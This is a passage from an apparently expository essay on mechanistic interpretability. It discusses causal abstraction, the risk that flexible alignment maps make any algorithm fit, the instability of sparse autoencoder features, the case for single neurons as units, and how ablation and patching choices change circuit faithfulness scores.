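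Hacking meant this as an argument for believing in entities, and it leaves most theories about them open. Successfully manipulating an entity is evidence only for the properties that the manipulation relies on. Joseph Priestley's success in making "dephlogisticated air", for example, was good evidence that the gas existed but not that his theory of it was correct.

The neurons in Qwen3-32B clearly exist, so Hacking's argument bears on the jobs that researchers assign to parts of the network. Breaking something by removing a part depends on very little about that part. A more demanding test would be to patch the halfway neurons with values from a question about the Eiffel Tower, so that the model answers "France" to the Lion King riddle. This should work only if the neurons have the content that their name implies. A few successes could still be luck, so researchers need a systematic way to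 decide which manipulations to try and what should happen in each.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a mathematical theory of when a network carries out an algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from others. An alignment then assigns each variable its own group of network parts and translates the activations of those parts into values of the variable. Some parts may be left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two respond to interventions in the same way:

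τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

An intervention i on the network L has a matching intervention ω(i) on the algorithm H, and the function τ translates the state of L into the state of H. Applying i to L and then translating with τ must give the same result as applying ω(i) to H.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. If so, one location in the network, such as a particular group of neurons, should hold x + y, and another should hold z.

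To test this, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which is patching where an algorithm is used to predict the network's output. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), with answer 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with partial sum 4 + 5 = 9. In the algorithm, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the source input, records the activations at the suspected location, and puts them in the same location during a run on the base input. If the network outputs 12, it has passed the test for this pair of inputs.

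It could also have passed with a different mechanism. If the location held y + z instead, the network would add the base's x, which is 1, to the source's 5 + 6 and still output 12. The table gives the expected output for each quantity the location might hold, assuming the rest of the network takes the remaining numbers from the base input.

| What the location holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 9) |
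|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 10 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), each number is 3 more than in the base, so the result shows only how many of the numbers the location holds, not which ones. The source (4, 6, 9) gives a different output for every row. This is one reason the 2021 paper requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs, at both the location of z and the location of the partial sum.

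Interchange interventions have an advantage over probing, in which researchers train a small model to read a quantity from a network's activations. A probe may find z at the first location even if the network doesn't use it there, while an interchange intervention shows whether it does. If the location's role is to supply x + y, replacing its activations with those from a source input with a different z but the same x and y should leave the output unchanged.

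### Interchange intervention accuracy

A trained network rarely agrees with an algorithm in every case, so researchers report how often it does. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If each input is three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the outputs agree for 930,000 of those pairs, the accuracy is 0.93. If the base and source are always the same input, the measure equals ordinary accuracy on the task.

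What counts as a good score depends on the task, because random guessing gives about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question but far less on sums that run from 0 to 27. The replacement values all come from real runs of the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks than allowing any value. This leaves open whether such swaps are always fair tests.

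The 2025 paper includes a case in which the right answer is known, because Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand. In the task, called hierarchical equality, the network receives two pairs of shapes and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then checks whether the two results are the same. Four of the network's neurons compare the first pair, and four others compare the second. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. The network's output matched the algorithm's in all 81² cases where one comparison's result was replaced with the result from another input, and in all 81³ cases where both were replaced with results from two other inputs.

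The method can also give a negative result, which makes a positive one more informative. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "some". A tree-shaped algorithm had produced the correct labels. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, reached 88% accuracy, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the algorithm's structure. An LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 46% and showed no such structure.

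### Why the map matters

In the hand-built network, each comparison had its own neurons. In trained networks, one quantity may be spread over many neurons that also carry other quantities. Researchers therefore often transform the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those, and transform back. This transformation is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search learns one by freezing the network's weights and adjusting a rotation of the activations until swapping the chosen coordinates makes the network's output match the algorithm's. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a learned linear map of this kind. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests the addition example in GPT-2 small, using 256 coordinates in each layer. It compares five hypotheses about whether a layer holds the three numbers separately, one of the three possible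 partial sums alongside the remaining number, or the total.

A rotation can only mix activations together in fixed proportions. A more flexible map could do some of the computing itself, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this removes all content from the test. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

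- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer has a different pattern of activations for every input, so the network never loses information about what the input was.
- In every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activations would produce it.
- Researchers can divide up the network's neurons so that their order matches the order of the algorithm's variables.
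- The network solves the task.

None of these is very demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certainly true of newly initialised transformers, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a model's last layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

The addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. A network might add y and z first and never compute x + y. Partway through, its activations still differ for every input, so a sufficiently flexible map can work out x, y and z from them, add x and y itself, and store the result in a new coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate from 3 to 9, the map converts the change back into activations that make the network output 12. The network therefore passes every test for computing x + y as an intermediate step, even though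 it never does so.

### Experiments with flexible maps

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice, since a proof that they exist does not show this. They used three types of map: the identity map, which uses the neurons as they are; linear maps; and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network. On the hierarchical equality task, with a three-layer network, linear maps reproduced an earlier finding that the comparisons are much harder to locate in the third layer. With non-linear maps, the score was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the comparisons depended on the type of map. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored above 80%.

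No type of map aligned the network with one algorithm, which first copies one of the four objects and then computes the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to find the alignment, since the information did seem to be in the network. So although the theorem applies to any algorithm, the maps that people can train do not yet align a network with every one.

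They also used the indirect object identification task, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave to") or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the non-linear map aligned the algorithm with the smaller ones too. It also aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. A model with random weights has no mechanism for tracking who gave what to whom, so the perfect score here is evidence about the map rather than the model.

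The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every step, including the first. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

### What could justify a restriction

The theorem no longer applies if the maps are restricted to linear ones, but researchers need a reason for that restriction, or the choice of map decides the result. The usual reason is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. Much interpretability work assumes it, but Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. Researchers also can't easily test the hypothesis with a method that already assumes it.

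The structure of a transformer gives a better reason. Every attention head and MLP starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so it can directly read a quantity that lies along a fixed direction. If reading a quantity takes an eight-layer network, and no later part of the model does a similar computation, the model probably can't use that quantity. This suggests that a map should be no more powerful than the parts of the network that read from the location it is applied to. That limit still allows some non-linear maps, especially in early layers, which have many layers after them.

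Researchers can also judge a map by whether it works on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it scored poorly. The variable is supposed to record the order of the names, whatever they are, so the poor score is strong evidence that the map had learned something about particular names. Testing on new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this, because the maps did generalise to those. The new material has to differ from the training sentences in a way that should not matter for the variable's proposed role.

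Sutter and colleagues find the linear maps intuitively more convincing because their scores followed the model's ability, but say they cannot formalize this intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps where there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise to accept some trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy. Researchers never settled similar debates about how powerful a probe should be.

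Names for a specific list of parts are much less exposed to this problem, because ablating head 9.9 or the 18 Lion King neurons uses the identity map, which cannot compute anything. But the identity map usually did worst in these experiments, so a researcher who looks only at single neurons may miss a quantity that the network does contain.

### Whether there is an explanation to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that a restriction on what counts as a mechanism reflects something in the network. Their "Explanatory View" holds that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. They argue that a network can handle new inputs only by picking up regularities in its training data, and that structure forms inside the network as it does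 so. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure the "ur-explanation", and argue that there is only one.

This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. If the network adds y and z first, the explanation "add x and y, then add z" is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. In the terms used earlier, a name would refer only if its role description were explanatorily faithful.

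But an explanation such as "discard the repeated name" is in words, and a layer of GPT-2 small is a list of numbers. To say that they match, someone has to translate between them, and Sutter and colleagues showed how much depends on the translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a possible answer because they tie understanding to compression. If the translation counts as part of the explanation, an explanation that needs an eight-layer network to find a single yes-or-no variable is a poor compression. They accept that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that do generalise, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

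*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) is less confident that researchers know what they are looking for. Its author began by treating circuits as units of selection, which survive or die out during training much as organisms do in evolution. But the predictions depended heavily on the exact definition of a circuit, and the simple definitions seemed inconsistent. The author now thinks that these apparent details are the main problem and that the field needs a clearer ontology of computation in networks. As a partial answer, the essay proposes looking for things that training selects together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also includes the question of how to divide up a network among the field's open problems.

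Philosophers would say that circuits lack clear identity conditions, which are rules for deciding when two descriptions pick out the same thing. This is compatible with much of the Explanatory View. Biologists knew that hearts pump blood without having a rule for exactly where the heart ends and the arteries begin. Similarly, researchers can test whether head 9.9 copies names without settling which other heads belong to its circuit. The missing rules matter more for the term "the IOI circuit", because it is supposed to specify which components belong, including whether a backup head or an early MLP does.

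## Which parts of a network can carry a name?

To list the members of a circuit, researchers must first decide what counts as a member. The indirect object identification circuit consists of attention heads, and the Lion King group consists of neurons. Between those two studies, many researchers decided that neither was the right unit. They instead trained a second network to find "features", which are directions in the original network's activation space that each stand for one concept. Since 2025, several groups have found that many of these features change when the second network is larger or starts from different random weights. Meanwhile, single neurons have turned out to be easier to understand than expected.

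### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron is "polysemantic" if it responds to inputs that seem unrelated. In a well-known example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that raters in a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model scored its neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is the most natural unit for the computation but not for human understanding.

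The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Suppose a network has to represent five concepts with two neurons. The two activations define a point on a plane, so the five directions can point outward from the centre, each 72 degrees from the next. A later component detects a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's direction.

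| Concepts present | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When one concept is present, that concept's reading is the highest. When A and C are both present, the highest reading is for B, which is absent. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together, or if the space has enough dimensions for the directions to be almost perpendicular. The scheme also makes the neurons hard to interpret. If the first neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate and A points along that axis, its activations for the five concepts are the values in the top row, so it responds to all five. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a similar five-concept scheme and an Anthropic experiment with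 a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

A polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes. The simplest is that the concepts' directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts along the diagonals of the plane of their activations. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

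### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, a second network might be able to find them. That is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the standard design as:

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is a list of activations from the language model, and z is a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature in the autoencoder's "dictionary". The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second line adds up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of W_dec, to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ and keeps the number of active features small, either by penalising active features or by allowing only the k largest (a "TopK" autoencoder). A researcher then reads the text on which a feature is active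 and labels the feature. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input.

The language model never computes z, but researchers hoped that the autoencoder would recover a fixed set of concepts that the model was using. However, they have to choose the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compared this choice to a "knob" for the resolution at which we see the model, where more features give a finer view. If that comparison is right, the features in a larger dictionary should be finer versions of those in a smaller one.

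### What happens when the dictionary changes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test whether sparse autoencoders find such a set, they trained eight on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Adding some of these features helped the smaller autoencoder reconstruct the layer's activations more accurately, so its own set had been incomplete. Adding others made the reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder then represented the same information twice. Those features could only replace similar ones.

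The smaller dictionaries are incomplete, while the larger ones can combine things that the network represents separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. Training favours the nine because it favours few active features, even though the network has no separate representation of blue squares. To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that the right dictionary size depends on the task, and were unsure whether canonical units exist.

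Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same text in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. Because features have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing between the dictionaries. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) By this measure, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

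Many of the unmatched features have good descriptions, which suggests that they aren't just noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction and had a description about characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might never have thought to name a part of the network after court citations.

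Some of this instability comes from the training method. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap increased with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for an older type of autoencoder than for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found much better agreement. This is probably in part because their autoencoders were smaller (16,384 features) and their matching rule compared only output directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

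The stable features also mattered more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of them from the imitation did far more harm to both the imitation and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation, but as a group they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Just as many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, many sets of features can describe this region, and each random start seems to have led to a different set. The region is a property of the language model, while the individual features inside it partly reflect the autoencoder's starting point.

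### Stable features that are really neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the MLP layers that the transcoders imitate. They found that many of the stable features had nearly the same input and output directions as a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for roughly half of all feature activity, and sometimes more.

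They then trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Two with a million features each shared only 22,000, and slightly under half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so a dictionary of a million features yielded about as many repeatable units as the layer already had.

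The neuron features also accounted for most of what the transcoder got right about the layer's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the layer and the transcoder each respond to a very small change in input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the other features. Those other features might do better under larger interventions, which this test did not cover.

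In another of their experiments, the features a transcoder learned depended heavily on where they started. In one setting, 11% of the features ended up with an input direction fairly close to a neuron's. When the researchers started the features at the neurons' own directions, the figure was 92%, and the transcoder reached the same accuracy faster. A transcoder can therefore imitate a layer equally well with very different dictionaries, so we can't infer from its accuracy which features the network uses.

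### The case for neurons

Neurons can be studied without a second network, but for years they seemed to give much larger circuits than features did. Arora and colleagues traced part of this gap to an unfair comparison. Earlier work had compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of an MLP's output, each of which is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations. Nothing in the architecture makes those coordinates special, whereas the activations are special because the MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

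A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the rest of the gap. The test was subject-verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness when the researchers set the other MLP neurons to their average activations. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them could change the answer.

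These results are about groups, whereas Cammarata's claim is about individual neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they can have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The essay attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to how neurons develop during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally also "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but each extension was a small step from the previous one.

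Cammarata also argues that small networks don't behave as superposition predicts. If they did, a network with too few neurons would pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. When the image network was retrained with a better architecture, smaller versions instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. How easy neurons are to interpret also depends on the network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a limited number of neurons to be active at once. A second model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to classify new examples by whether the neuron was active. The classifications were correct 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That score was 43% higher than for an ordinary network with the same prediction error.

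Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what a person counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one thing or three. Cammarata does not consider a single score very important and included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

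### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried to reduce the role of judgement. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. For each forward pass separately, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 2.9%. Most of the influence therefore comes from strong activations, which they define as positive activations above a neuron's 97th percentile and negative ones below its 3rd.

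AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the passages where the neuron did not fire were random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a description as vague as "American places" might do nearly as well. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token and substitute the simulated values for the real ones. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The model also wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture something general.

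The descriptions work best when neurons activate strongly, which is also when the neurons matter most. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same limit in other models. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over the whole range. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that an important neuron usually has only a few functions, which a short description can cover.

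### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to many things, but its contribution to the residual stream always lies along the same line. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore judged neurons by what they add to the stream as well as by what activates them.

They translated the vectors into words with the "J-lens", a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). According to Elie's *J-space, open models*, the J-lens is computed by nudging the residual stream at some layer, recording how the final layer changes, and averaging over many positions and prompts. This gives a matrix that maps any direction at that layer to its typical effect on the final layer. Multiplying that effect by the matrix that produces the logits shows which tokens the direction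 makes more likely.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". It looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an existing automated description, based on the text that activates it, did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations of neurons by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This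 is what one would expect if "John" neurons, "Gospel" neurons and others each contribute part of an answer.

The 1% figure is lower than older estimates of polysemanticity partly because the standard is different. A neuron that fires on ten unrelated topics passes if its output has one meaning each time. The J-lens may also miss some outputs, such as one that corresponds to no word and that only a later attention head uses. Gurnee and colleagues built it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and they think a much larger volume of automatic processing underlies these concepts.

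### Objections to neurons as units

Goodfire measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counting the neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors between 1.4 and 6.1.

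The same study questions Goodfire's figure itself. Tigges and colleagues left a "shared" expert that processes every token untouched. Including it raises the share of the model's active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. The router may also partly explain how selective the expert neurons look, because it sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

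These results weaken the idea that a large network as a whole is easy to read, since nobody can study 286,000 neurons for every token. They do less to weaken the case for naming individual parts, because keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact is much harder than keeping its preference for "are" over "is", for which Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons.

A more direct problem for neurons is that a network may use concepts that have no single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three polysemantic neurons involved in one layer, but no dedicated "red" neuron. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did respond specifically to red. Transcoders also had features for particular two-word phrases. For 76% of the 1,500 phrases tested, the text that most activated the feature chosen for the phrase contained that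 phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases as units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than single neurons did. This is compatible with Cammarata's claim of clean neurons, because that claim is about much newer networks.

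Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained network that is close to its full capacity to have superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Superposition is much more necessary in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write into a stream of only 768 numbers. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference of the kind that made A and C look like B, and Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another reason to doubt superposition in the MLPs is that a method for splitting up a network's weights found fewer active parts there than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers can name neurons directly but still need something like a dictionary to say what a position in the residual stream contains.

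Naming dictionary directions or neuron outputs relies on the assumption that a direction has one meaning. As a counterexample, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. These results show that a description of what a neuron writes at one strength may be false at another, although Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so they are not evidence that a network's own neurons do.

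### What each choice means for a name

A neuron can be identified by its position in the network. Anyone with the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can find neuron 2760 in layer 28, the one that adds "John", and it would be there even if nobody had ever described it. To identify a dictionary feature, such as "the Einstein feature", a researcher also has to supply the autoencoder it came from, because one of another size, or trained from another random start, may contain no such feature. The feature's direction exists in the network's activation space, but every other direction does too, so its existence doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers can find that out only by intervening on the network.

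This makes reference less certain for features. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for Einstein, and a smaller one represents him by combining features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The phrase "the model's Einstein feature" could then partially refer, in Field's sense, to both the single direction and the combination. If someone means only "feature number 500 in this dictionary", the reference is clear, but the name is partly about the dictionary.

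Being able to locate a unit doesn't show that its name describes it correctly. The 12 "capital neurons" were real neurons, but the description of their role was wrong. No single neuron in that layer of Gemma 3 4B stands for red, yet "responds to red" may accurately describe a feature that combines several neurons. Anyone who proposes a role for a neuron or a feature has to test the role itself.

For a neuron, the role description should also specify the pole and the strength of activation, since the evidence mostly concerns strong activations and the two poles can have different roles. It should also make clear whether it describes what activates the neuron or what the neuron writes. "The password neuron" and "the John neuron" could name the same neuron, but only the second name fits both of the prompts that Shone and Dunlap show. Like "the password neuron", "the Lion King neurons" is based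 on the subject of a prompt. It doesn't describe what each of the 18 neurons writes, and even 18 accurate descriptions of single neurons might not explain what the group does together.

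## Which interventions are fair tests of a named mechanism?

To learn what a group of neurons does together, researchers have to intervene on the whole group, and the result can depend on which intervention they use. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting the 12 "capital neurons" to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, but giving them the values they take on other capital questions barely changed it.

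### How a constant signal can look like a mechanism

Without the second test, the evidence for these neurons would look strong, and it included more than the comparison with random neurons. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12, and the effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of its members' individual effects. The pattern held for rephrased questions, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten original questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the order of the two options.

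The correct letter is A for some questions and B for others, so neurons that added a fixed amount to the logit for A would help with the first kind and hurt with the second. These neurons help with both, so they probably strengthen information that other parts of the network supply. Suppose, for example, that the margin is (7 + a) × e, where a is a neuron's activation and e is the evidence from elsewhere in the network about which city is right. If a is 2.5 and e is 1, the margin is 9.5. Setting a to zero lowers the margin to 7, a drop of 26%. If the neuron's activation on a question about another country is 2.6, substituting that value only changes the margin to 9.6. The neuron in this example has a large effect on the margin, but its activation carries little information about which city is right.

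Yavuz also tested whether the neurons encode the answer's letter. The test replaced their values with values from questions that had either the same correct letter or the other one. Neither kind of replacement changed the margin by more than about 1%.

### What each replacement value removes

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) says the choice of replacement value should depend on what a circuit is supposed to explain, because only zero ablation removes what stays constant across prompts. For the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the paper recommends zero ablation to researchers who want to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who want only the parts that choose between the names.

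The choice of replacement value also explains why ACDC, an automated search, recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers with zeros but did poorly with values from corrupted prompts. One of these transformers computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses its input only for each character's position. Positions are the same in every text of a given length, so replacing that input with its value from another text changes nothing, and a search based on resampling leaves the connection out. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so a search based on zeros keeps the connection. The circuit treated as correct was the one for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the search results with the circuit for resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

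In trained networks, the correct circuit is unknown, and the scores vary widely with the test procedure. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then re-tested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Ablating the edges outside the circuit, rather than whole heads, raised the typical score to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger logit advantage than the full model did. Ablating with resampled activations instead of average ones lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. The score also depended on whether they averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the circuit recovers 100% of the average difference, but the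 average of the two percentages is 137.5%. The circuit also matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a less arbitrary replacement value, the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. Zero and the average are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss. Optimal ablation therefore removes a part's response to the input with as little other damage as a constant can do. Searches based on it produced smaller circuits with lower loss. The capital neurons would probably look unimportant under this method, because replacing them with their average already did almost no damage. Like mean ablation, though, optimal ablation can leave a useful steady signal in place, so it is a poor test of whether a network depends on one.

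### The corrupted prompt and the output measure

Researchers who patch between a normal and a corrupted prompt must also choose how to corrupt the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two methods. One replaces a word or phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the numbers that represent the word or phrase when it enters the network. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers look more important for recalling facts, with a peak effect two to five times as high as with word replacement.

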